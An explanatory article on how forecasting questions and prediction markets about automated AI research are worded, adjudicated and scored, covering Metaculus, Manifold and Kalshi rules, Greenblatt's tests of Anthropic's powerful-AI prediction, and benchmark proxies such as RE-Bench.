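# How Forecasting Questions About Automated AI Research Are Worded, Judged and Resolved

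## How forecasting questions and bets are settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability, and somebody later declares what happened and checks the answers against it. Forecasters call this declaration the question's resolution, and the written rules behind it the resolution criteria. Forecasting websites, betting exchanges and survey researchers all pose such questions about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who now design, train and test AI systems. People often quote a forecast without its criteria, which is risky because two questions with nearly the same title can resolve on quite different events.

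### The parts of a question

Nobody could settle the question "Will AI replace a machine learning researcher by 2028?" as it is worded, though most people who follow the field would have a view on it. A machine learning researcher devises and runs experiments on programs that learn from data, which include nearly all of today's AI.

The worst gap is that the question doesn't define the triggering event, which is what has to happen for the answer to be Yes. "Replace" might mean that a company dismisses a researcher and gives the work to a model, that it leaves a vacancy unfilled, or only that a model could do the job. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-made forecasts, gives a milder example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Yes could mean that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, puts out a press release, gets a testing permit or carries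 a paying passenger. Those events would come months apart, while the ones that might count as replacing a researcher could come years apart.

A question's resolution source is the document, dataset or person used to settle it. Metaculus, the best-known forecasting website, distinguishes two ways of using one. Some questions track what a particular body states, such as the electoral votes a candidate wins according to the Electoral College. Others are about the truth, and the source is just an acceptable approximation, as with American COVID-19 deaths according to the Centers for Disease Control. Metaculus concedes that in many cases nobody can tell which use the question's author meant. The difference could affect how the researcher question resolves. Suppose OpenAI claims to have replaced a researcher and outside experts don't believe it. The question resolves Yes if it tracks OpenAI's statements,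 but may not if it is about the truth.

The deadline in the example is ambiguous, because some readers will take "by 2028" to mean before 1 January 2028 and others will include all of that year. It is also unclear whether only the event must happen by the deadline or the proof must arrive by then too. On questions that ask for a date, Metaculus records when the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive later.

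A fallback rule covers what happens if the source disappears, changes or doesn't publish the needed information. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a media outlet that closes before the question is due to be resolved, a risk that grows with the length of the forecast. By default, Metaculus staff will try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one unless the question's text forbids it. Kalshi, an American betting exchange, reserved a similar power in a 2022 filing with its regulator. Neither default helps much when the source still exists but doesn't publish the fact in question, which is the more likely problem with an AI company.

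Last comes the adjudicator, the person, panel or platform that applies the criteria and declares the outcome.

Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a contract on whether a leading AI company will halt research, has every part of a complete question. The trigger is that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training on any model, or any other AI research, "for safety reasons". The sources are those four companies and The New York Times. The deadline is a calendar date that Kalshi sets for each version, with expiry at 10:00 AM Eastern Time, or earlier if the trigger occurs. Kalshi is the adjudicator, and if it cannot determine a value on the day, the fallback is that it decides the payouts under its own rulebook. The drafting is careful but still leaves room for argument, because the contract sets no minimum length for a pause and does not define "safety reasons".

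### Who decides, venue by venue

Thousands of people submit probabilities on Metaculus rather than placing bets. The site combines these into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and forecasters earn scores and sometimes tournament prizes. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. *Question writing*, the site's guide for authors, forbids question writers from reserving that power for themselves, and the competition rules let Metaculus make the final decision "at its sole discretion". In practice, the administrators treat the resolution criteria as something like a legal contract and stay close to the text. Background notes beneath a question supply context, but the criteria override them if the two conflict. For a few questions that it considers exceptionally important, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the outcome.

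Manifold is a prediction market where people use play money, called mana, to buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Whoever creates a market resolves it and may use their own judgment, though moderators overturn a resolution in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's guidance, other users can also resolve some abandoned markets when the answer is obvious.

Strict and loose standards for wording questions each have drawbacks. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the answer that seems clear to most people, on what they consider a technicality. The commenter also found the average Manifold market far too vague, but thought that many questions would never get asked if every author had to meet Metaculus's standard. That seems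 right, especially for AI research, where the interesting questions tend to be vague.

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. A winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so a price of 26 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 26%. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote to settle the most contested cases. Polymarket warns traders that a market's title only describes the question and that "the rules define how it resolves". Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, the exchange applies the contract's rules to information from the named source, which takes from an hour to more than twelve hours after a market closes. Underdog, a betting company that passes customers'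 trades to Kalshi, says in *How Markets Are Settled* that Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee makes the decision.

Expert surveys are less formal. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, puts questions about AI to specialists and to forecasters with strong track records. The organisers of such surveys write the questions and, if anyone scores the answers, usually do that too. Many survey questions about distant decades are never scored and serve as a record of opinion.

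In a private bet, two people write their own terms and stake money or reputation on the outcome. They have no staff to appeal to if they disagree about the result, so careful bettors name a judge in advance. Others rely on each other's good faith.

### Outcomes and scores

A binary question resolves to Yes or No. Other questions resolve to a number or a date, which can fall outside the range forecasters could choose from. For example, Metaculus resolved a question about a SpaceX booster flight as later than 29 March 2022, the last date available. On Manifold, a creator can also resolve a Yes/No market to a percentage if the truth seems to lie in between.

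Some questions are closed without an answer. Since April 2023, Metaculus has used two labels for these. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Nobody gets a score in either case. The equivalent on Manifold is N/A, which only moderators and staff can apply. Traders get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold at a profit has to return the profit. Here, "annulled" refers to all three outcomes.

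Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They work for FutureSearch and were comparing Metaculus with their own system, so they had a stake in the result. Their system used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and later resolve them, and an expert forecaster checked 100 of the resolutions by hand. The expert found two clear errors, one false Yes and one false No. Three more questions needed annulling because the data was unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection, and the agents had caught only one of the three. These questions had advantages that a question about the automation of research in 2030 lacks. They covered matters such as regulation, markets and court cases, were due within about three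 months, and had already passed a filter for clarity.

A wrong resolution does more harm than an annulment, and the Brier score shows how much. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

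Suppose Ana forecasts 90%, Ben forecasts 20%, and the event happens. If the adjudicator correctly declares Yes, Ana scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the adjudicator wrongly declares No, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.04, which makes Ana look like a bad forecaster and Ben like an excellent one.

Averaged over twenty questions, that one mistake still raises Ana's mean score by 0.04. That is more than the 0.015 gap Bosse and colleagues measured between forecasts by Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149), two of Google's and OpenAI's best models of late 2025. An error can easily reverse the ranking of forecasters who disagreed on the question, but if everyone agreed, it would worsen everyone's score about equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Metaculus scores individuals by other formulas and markets pay in cash, but a wrong resolution does similar damage there.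 Someone who paid 90 cents for a Yes share on an event that happened loses the 90 cents if the question is wrongly resolved No.

### Event, report and resolution

The event, the public report of the event and the resolution are separate things, and a forecaster's score depends only on the resolution.

Let r be the probability that the question resolves Yes. A forecaster who answers p can expect a Brier score of r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p², which simplifies to (p − r)² + r(1 − r). She controls only the squared term, which is smallest when p equals r, so her best answer is always the probability of a Yes resolution, even if she gives the event itself a different probability. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that AI will replace a researcher before the deadline, but expects acceptable proof to appear in only half of those cases. If the question resolves No without proof, her best answer is 40%, and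 a reader who takes that as her probability for the event will be off by a factor of two.

A market's title can differ from the rule that settles it. In April 2026, the broker Solflare's listing of the Kalshi market *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The market pays out if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI as the source. The prices therefore reflect the chance of an announcement. OpenAI could build AGI without announcing it, or announce a system that hardly anybody else accepts as AGI.

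The question about pausing research shows the difference between an event, the report of it and the resolution of a question. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the chance of a pause before 2027 at 13%. On 18 August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause, together with new security protocols after a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The event was the halt inside OpenAI, and the report was OpenAI's statement and the coverage of it. To resolve the question, Kalshi has to decide whether an acceptable source documents a pause "for safety reasons", and whether tightening security after a hack counts as one. Which sources are acceptable depends on where a trader looks, because the broker's page lists only The New York Times, while Kalshi's contract terms include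 the AI companies' own releases.

Different wording could also have changed the answer. A similar Manifold question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, was copied from Metaculus with a deadline at the end of 2025. It required a company to announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size. A halt to only part of a company's training could satisfy Kalshi's trigger but not Manifold's.

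Sometimes the event a question asks about has already happened when the question is written. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one, but the question's author didn't know, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. An author asking about events inside an AI company could more easily make the same mistake, because those events are harder for outsiders to learn about.

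### Why an election is easier

For a question about an election, the event, the report of it and the question's resolution almost coincide. Officials count the votes and must by law publish the count, and one candidate takes office on a known date. Under Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, a market settles only after the source agency confirms the official result. This rule is sensible when there is an official result.

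AI research becomes automated gradually. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy in which the company defines dangerous levels of capability, has two levels for AI that improves AI. According to the Manifold market *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, a model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. These levels are far apart, and a company could move from one to the other without any single day on which its research became automated.

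These definitions are also OpenAI's own. There is no agreed definition, so another laboratory could just as reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. The market settles "as reported by OpenAI", so OpenAI defines the level, measures its own model against it and chooses what to publish. Outsiders therefore have to forecast both the company's technology and what it will disclose, and this also affects the market's prices.

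Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No, whatever the facts. It also normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. The expert who checked resolutions for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, with AI help. Finding out whether a laboratory has automated its research would take an investigator weeks and require access that the laboratory might not grant, so question writers have good reason to ask about something they can look up instead.

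## Turning "AI replaces a researcher" into a testable statement

Most predictions about automated AI research can't be checked as first stated. To turn one into a forecasting question, someone has to decide which sentence counts as the prediction, what would show that it had come true, by when, and how sure its author was. Each decision makes the prediction easier to check but may also take it further from what its author meant.

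### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and operate any digital interface a human worker can. They would reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

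In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to turn Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI into a statement that events could prove false. He had to choose between several versions of the prediction, and went with "we expect", which he assumed meant a probability of about 50%. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which allows for the whole of 2027 and commits the company to much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that it could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. One reader of Greenblatt's LessWrong post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, found the essay's position much more defensible and thought Anthropic was only loosely committed to the bolder one. Anthropic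 has since used the phrase "in the next few years", which no event in 2027 could refute.

He then had to say what powerful AI would be able to do. Anthropic's list of properties doesn't mention replacing AI researchers, so Greenblatt inferred from it that powerful AI could do three things:

- Automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, so that AI progress continues without human help at least about as fast as people could drive it.
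- Automate the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company or laboratory, in most relevant fields, once it has enough context.
- Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take on perhaps a quarter of that work in America.

He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, then charitably extended the deadline to the end of the first half. He would count the prediction as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI plainly couldn't do even one of the three things.

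This rule defines when the prediction fails more clearly than when it succeeds. If AI could automate AI research by July 2027 but not most office work, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. Greenblatt thought that Anthropic had at minimum predicted automated AI research, and that this would be fairly easy to settle, at least for employees of AI companies. Everyone else might have to wait to find out if a company did not release its best model.

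Greenblatt's tests all concern remote work, so they mostly leave out the robots and laboratory equipment in the original description. They also mostly leave out the "extremely good novels" that Amodei's essay promised. But they may demand more than Anthropic did, because they are about replacing whole research staffs, and a Nobel Prize winner is one person. Greenblatt conceded that Amodei might not have meant to include the variety of minds in a large company. In that case, powerful AI could do any single job there without being able to do all of them together, and Anthropic could fairly object to being judged wrong by Greenblatt's tests.

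Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. His main reason was a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had been growing exponentially. On that trend, AI would reach tasks that take a person about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which is well short of a research engineer's whole job, let alone a researcher's. He also expected AI to take a long time to gain the last few missing skills.

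A single question wouldn't do much to show whether Greenblatt or Anthropic had the better view. Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic's 50% and Greenblatt's 6% are equally likely to be the right forecast. If powerful AI doesn't arrive, an outcome Greenblatt gave 94% and Anthropic 50%, the reader should put 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50), or about 65%, on Greenblatt's view. If it does arrive, the reader should put 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or about 89%, on Anthropic's. Non-arrival is the more likely outcome, but it would change the reader's view less and would be known only after most of the time for acting on it had passed.

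### Milestones along the way

Greenblatt therefore wanted predictions that people could check sooner. Amodei had made one in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true, but he also disliked the measure, because the share of lines that AI writes is a poor guide to how much useful work gets done. Anthropic's employees reported that AI sped them up by only 20–40% at a time when it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

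Lacking a better timeline from Anthropic, he derived one from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might automate its own development. He placed powerful AI in September 2027 of the scenario, halfway between its milestones for the superhuman AI researcher and the superhuman remote worker. He estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had it in June 2025. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, the scenario's remaining 27 months had to fit into 17, so he compressed the timeline to roughly 60% of its length.

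The scenario also includes a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman coder arrives six months before powerful AI in the scenario and about three and a half months before in Greenblatt's version, where he filled in the earlier dates partly by judgment.

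| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Usually completes tasks that take many months; does a junior engineer's job with some management |
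| December 2026 | Not stated in words | Automates research engineering fully or almost fully |
| February 2027 | Not stated in words | Automates all AI research and development fully or almost fully |
| March 2027 | Not stated in words | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

A 5× speed-up here means that AI helps as much as if every engineer thought, typed and talked five times faster. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6× at the start of April 2026. That was below the 1.8× required for the timeline, but apparently ahead of his own earlier forecast of around 1.75× by the end of the year.

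These figures are one outsider's estimates, and they depend heavily on how he words the question. Greenblatt thinks that engineers asked how much longer their current work would take without AI might answer 3–20×. But people have shifted towards tasks AI is good at, including some they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with or been able to do. He prefers to ask how much faster they would have to work before they'd happily give up AI, which gives 1.6×. An adjudicator who asked engineers about their current work could have declared June's "almost 3×" met in April.

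The wording of the task milestones matters just as much, because AI can complete much longer tasks of some kinds than of others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reported that AI could often complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy and cheap to check. He said he had clearly underestimated this. Most AI research requires expensive experiments to check the results or good judgment to choose what to try. On a random sample of an AI company's engineering tasks, weighted by value, he guessed that AI matched the company's own engineers only on tasks of about five hours.

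His September 2026 milestone specifies randomly sampled tasks. Without that requirement, someone could have claimed it was met in the spring by pointing to a few enormous but easily checked projects. But the requirement also makes the milestone harder to resolve because, as he acknowledged, sampling tasks fairly is messy.

Other forecasters define automation by whether an organisation would give up its human workers before its AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses an "Automated Coder" milestone, which AI reaches when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Ajeya Cotra's similar "parity" milestone is reached in a field when an organisation would be better off firing every human in it than going back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research notes that parity in AI research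 is a lower bar than full automation, under which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity and about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028.

These tests avoid arguments about which skills count. But no company is likely to face the choice they describe, so an adjudicator would have to guess what a company would do.

### Three markets on Manifold

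Individual Manifold users have tried to define similar milestones in a few paragraphs. *AI for AI 1* (2024) asks when AI will do "intern-level" machine learning engineering, and sums up the test as "there is a model that I can use instead of hiring an intern". The model should turn a paper into rough but runnable code, tune an existing model's settings, graph its training and compare two algorithms, without blunders such as testing a model on its own training data. It needn't invent new algorithms or make code run faster. The market's creator warned that it would "resolve somewhat subjectively" and took a month to adjust the criteria in response to feedback.

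In May 2026, the option for 1 January 2026 still stood at 75%, four months after that date. Either traders didn't know how the creator would judge the AI of 2025, or nobody had bothered to correct the probability.

Manifold's *AI for AI 2* (2024) sets a "senior-level" standard. The AI must implement, test and benchmark a paper's method from the paper alone, optimise models for particular hardware, debug code that runs across many machines and suggest small improvements to algorithms. The creator defined the job as senior engineers did it in 2024, so that the standard wouldn't keep shifting as engineers moved on to whatever AI still couldn't do. Only technical work counts, so the AI needn't give beautiful presentations.

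The creator also requires the AI to be deployed, mostly to make the market simpler to resolve. A chatbot that could talk a person through the work but lacked the tools to do it wouldn't count. The creator expects a qualifying AI to be better than the engineers they know at random start-ups but worse than those they know at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Someone who doesn't know those engineers couldn't apply this standard. In June 2025 the market stood at 50% for the start of 2027, with only four traders.

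Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* compares AI with the average human researcher who isn't using AI. The AI must do everything "a current AI researcher does", including having ideas, brainstorming with coworkers, reviewing code and writing papers, but it only needs to do so in one branch of the field. One commenter asked whether a narrow system that improved language models faster than people can would be enough. The creator repeated the list and added that the question was basically equivalent to asking about transformative AI.

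Another commenter objected to the brainstorming requirement, because an AI that produced a better algorithm than any existing one, along with the paper, would seem better than humans at AI research but could still fail the criteria for not talking with colleagues. Someone, apparently the creator, eventually wrote, "Due to the subjective resolution criteria, I've sold my positions". Selling was decent, because a creator who holds shares can profit from their own verdict, but the criteria remained as subjective as before.

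### An AI that builds a speech transcriber

More formal wording can fail too. The Metaculus question "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" resolves when an AI could produce a general-purpose programming system on request. That system must itself be able to write, "from scratch", a deep-learning program that transcribes speech. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all modern AI.

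Some commenters argued that AI had already met this condition. A modern language model can write a short, standard program that downloads public recordings with transcripts and trains a standard network to transcribe speech. The request is for a system that builds such a transcriber, but a language model can also write the standard code for training another coding model. Running that code would take an enormous amount of computing power, which the criteria don't limit.

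Such a demonstration would show little, because the AI would have followed known recipes to make systems worse than those that already exist. The question's background text shows that its author had in mind an AI that could design upgrades to itself and so improve faster and faster. But an AI can build a system to a known design without being able to design a better one, and the criteria don't require the new system to be better than the old one. "From scratch" could mean that the network must have a new design, or merely that its training must start from nothing.

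Metaculus usually gives a question's criteria priority over its background, which would favour the literal reading. Forecasters presumably expected a stricter reading, because in 2025 Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Futures* still listed a median estimate of 24 April 2028 from 627 forecasters.

### Common faults in AI questions

People who write forecasting questions about AI have catalogued the ways such questions go wrong, and the examples above illustrate most of them. The simplest is ambiguity, where a term has several meanings. "Powerful AI" is ambiguous, and so is "speed-up", for which answers range from 1.6× to 20×.

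A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover every possible outcome. Greenblatt's rule doesn't cover the case where AI can automate research but not office work by July 2027. The "better than humans" market is also underspecified, because a "current" researcher could be someone working when the creator wrote the question or when it resolves.

Spurious resolution happens when an event satisfies the letter of a question but not its spirit, as a speech transcriber that follows a recipe would. AI can also achieve what a question was meant to capture without meeting its exact terms. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts judged the milestones for sorting long lists and writing good Python code unmet, because the survey required a certain type of neural network to do these things in a certain way and AI had done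 them differently.

Sometimes a question's outcome depends mostly on something that has little to do with its subject. The answer to a question about when AI will master the game Angry Birds may depend on whether any capable team tries. The deployment clause in the senior-level market carries this risk, because a company could have a suitable AI and decide not to release it.

Question writers also choose bad thresholds. The last fraction of a percent of any job may resist automation for mundane reasons, so asking about 100% can give a very different date from asking about 99%. For an extreme example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI gets ever closer to automating all AI research without reaching 100%. In that model, the answer to a question about 100% is "never", however little is left for people to do.

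A question can also be flawed because it gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Someone who thinks the world will end in a given year gains nothing by betting on it, because they couldn't collect the winnings. A trader who expects fully automated AI research to lead quickly to catastrophe, or to make play money irrelevant, has a similar reason to stay out of the "better than humans" market.

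### A shared dictionary

One proposed remedy is an open-source dictionary of AI terms for question writers. Writers wouldn't have to redefine the same words for every question, and anyone who solved an edge case could record the solution for others. Each question would list the dictionary's version number, so later improvements wouldn't change what earlier forecasters had agreed to. Writers using a word in a different sense would mark it with a caret (^).

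The entry for "automatable" defines a job as automatable if a machine can outperform the median employee, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. By this definition, the job of elevator operator was automatable as of 2019, but the job of epidemiologist was not.

That definition is much clearer than "replace", but it means something different. If a median machine learning engineer costs $200,000 a year, the job would count as automatable even if the machine cost $2 billion a year, and no employer would replace the engineer at that price. Defining a term can ensure that everyone means the same thing by it, but it can still be the wrong term for the question.

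### Precise criteria or a trusted judge

Precise criteria are easier to judge, but they are also easier to meet with a result that misses the point of the question. One reason to be precise is honesty. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, complains that people will say AI can never reason but not that it will never beat a human at Go, because events could prove the second claim wrong. Anthropic's prediction has the same problem, since its several wordings make it easy to say afterwards that the company meant something else. Precision also protects forecasters from a judge's mood and lets people who have never met the question's author take part.

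An exactly worded question can still be a poor test of whether AI can replace a researcher. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires an AI to improve itself three times in a row, by at least 5% each time on a standardised benchmark, with no human intervention between cycles. This is about as exact as such questions get, but the 5% is still ambiguous. From a score of 50%, three relative gains of 5% lead to about 58%, while three gains of five percentage points lead to 65%. An extra sentence could fix that, but it would be harder to fix the problem that an AI might achieve either result on an undemanding benchmark without being able to replace a single researcher.

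The need for precision also limits what people ask. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* avoids questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately", such as ones about what OpenAI has in secret. That is sensible for a market, but it leaves out some of the scenario's most important events.

The alternative is to state the intention plainly and let somebody judge. Some entries in the *Long list of AI questions* resolve according to the best estimate of a "resolution council", so the list can include questions about, for example, an AI that could automate 65% of current labour. A judge can reject the recipe-following speech transcriber and accept the brilliant AI that never brainstorms. The drawback is that forecasters must also predict the judge's decision, and the intern-level market's 75% shows how hard it can be to separate that prediction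 from a forecast about AI.

It seems hard to judge whether AI has replaced a researcher without a human judge, because every precise criterion so far leaves out something most people would consider essential. Exact numbers work better for intermediate steps, where a bad proxy does less damage and forecasters can soon replace it. One Manifold user created a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, that resolves according to whether the user will feel comfortable calling the AI that resolves Metaculus's question AGI. In April 2026 its seven traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%.

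## Benchmark scores as stand-ins for research ability

Many of the exact numbers in questions about automated AI research come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A question writer who uses a benchmark as a proxy can name the benchmark, a score, a deadline and who will report the score, instead of having to define research. The adjudicator then only has to look up a number, provided someone has run the right AI on the right tasks under conditions the question allows.

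### What an RE-Bench score means

METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) to measure how far AI can automate AI research and development. It has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or speeding up code that runs on AI chips. The AI starts with working code and tries to improve it as much as possible. Scores improve with faster code on two tasks, a lower loss (a measure of a model's error) on three and a higher win rate on two.

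Nobody can average seconds, losses and win rates directly, so METR puts every result on a common scale, where the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. In its simplest form the conversion is:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

If the starting code takes 100 seconds to run and the expert's version takes 60, an AI that cuts the time to 50 seconds scores (50 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 1.25. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks and can be well above 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the ceiling at about 1.82, using estimates of the best that people could do with a week on each task. Some forecasters predicted scores above that, probably because they hadn't thought about a ceiling.

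Human scores depend heavily on the time allowed per task. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the median engineer in METR's tests scored 0.05 with two hours per task and 0.66 with eight. At the 90th percentile, the scores were 0.20 and 1.22.

### The market at 1.27

Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* resolves Yes for a given year if an AI has scored above 1.27 on RE-Bench before that year begins. Its resolution source is AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI and runs a yearly forecasting survey with AI Futures Project.

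According to Binksmith and colleagues, the figure of 1.27 comes from keeping the best of eight human runs of eight hours each, at an estimated cost of $10,000, rather than from any one expert's score. That makes it a harder target than a typical expert's score, but it is still limited to a day's work. With a week per task, people could perhaps reach 1.5 to 1.8. The market would therefore resolve Yes if an AI scored 1.3, even though a good engineer could do better in a week.

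The market's copy shows 6% for a qualifying score before 2026 and 84% for one before 2027. One trader didn't understand why the price had been so low, since a related market with the same criteria and source was at 57% for a score of at least 1.4 by the end of the year. An AI can't reach 1.4 without passing 1.27, so for the same deadline this market should have been at 57% or higher.

The best score the survey's organisers accepted for 2025 was 1.13, so the answer for "before 2026" is No. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro got that score on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, would have done better if anyone had tested them.

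The two missing tasks could also have changed the answer. To average 1.27 over all seven, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed to average (7 × 1.27 − 5 × 1.13) / 2 = 1.62 on the other two. Whether it could have done so depends on which two are missing, because the estimated ceilings range from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. The No resolution shows only that AI Digest had no score above 1.27 to report, which is weaker evidence than the market's title suggests.

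It is also unclear how the market would resolve if Claude Opus 4.5, which existed in 2025, scored 1.3 in a test run after that year. The rules don't specify whether the model or the score has to come before the deadline, and they have no fallback in case AI Digest stops reporting RE-Bench scores.

Other versions of the RE-Bench question did no better. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) attracted 16 forecasters, whose estimate of 0.933 was too low. Manifold's question of the same title apparently paid out across all six of its score ranges, with only 20% going to the range that contains 1.13.

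### What forecasters got right in 2025

The 1.13 comes from AI Digest's first survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks, and the rest covered company revenue, public opinion and OpenAI's safety-framework thresholds. Epoch AI published the results:

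| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Score when the survey opened | Score after o3, if different | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improve machine learning code | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in Python software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
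| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems with checkable answers | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which is why there are two columns of starting scores. The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure of, and about 87% of the RE-Bench ranges contained the result.

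That is a good record, but several of the numbers are less reliable than they look. The starting score of 24% on FrontierMath was the organisers' adjustment of OpenAI's own result for o3, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was about 18.7%, so the gain by its measurements was 22 points, compared with about 17 in the table. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

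The OSWorld result is the hardest to interpret. Epoch AI first gave it as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Computer science students had completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so the correction moved AI from clearly below the human score to just above it. Neither AI score is properly comparable with the students' score, because OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July. Someone resolving a question about when AI would beat people on OSWorld could have either counted this result or rejected it.

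### Which AI runs count

AI can often get a higher score by trying many times or using enormous computing power, so AI Digest has rules on which results are eligible. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* gives the rules for one benchmark in the 2026 survey. The AI may use tools, browse the web and run inside software that helps it work, as long as it has no systematic unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. If its training included the answers, the organisers can adjust or reject the score.

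The most important unfair advantage is best-of-k grading, in which the AI makes k attempts and the benchmark's own scoring program picks the best. A real engineer with several candidate solutions would have to work out which was right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An AI that solves a problem on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time.

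The 2026 rules bar best-of-k grading on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which tests AI on research and engineering bottlenecks, because people who face such problems usually have no program to tell them when they've found the answer. The RE-Bench market allows it because METR's engineers could also see their scores as they worked. Best-of-k grading makes a big difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61 on RE-Bench in 2024 came from taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts on each task.

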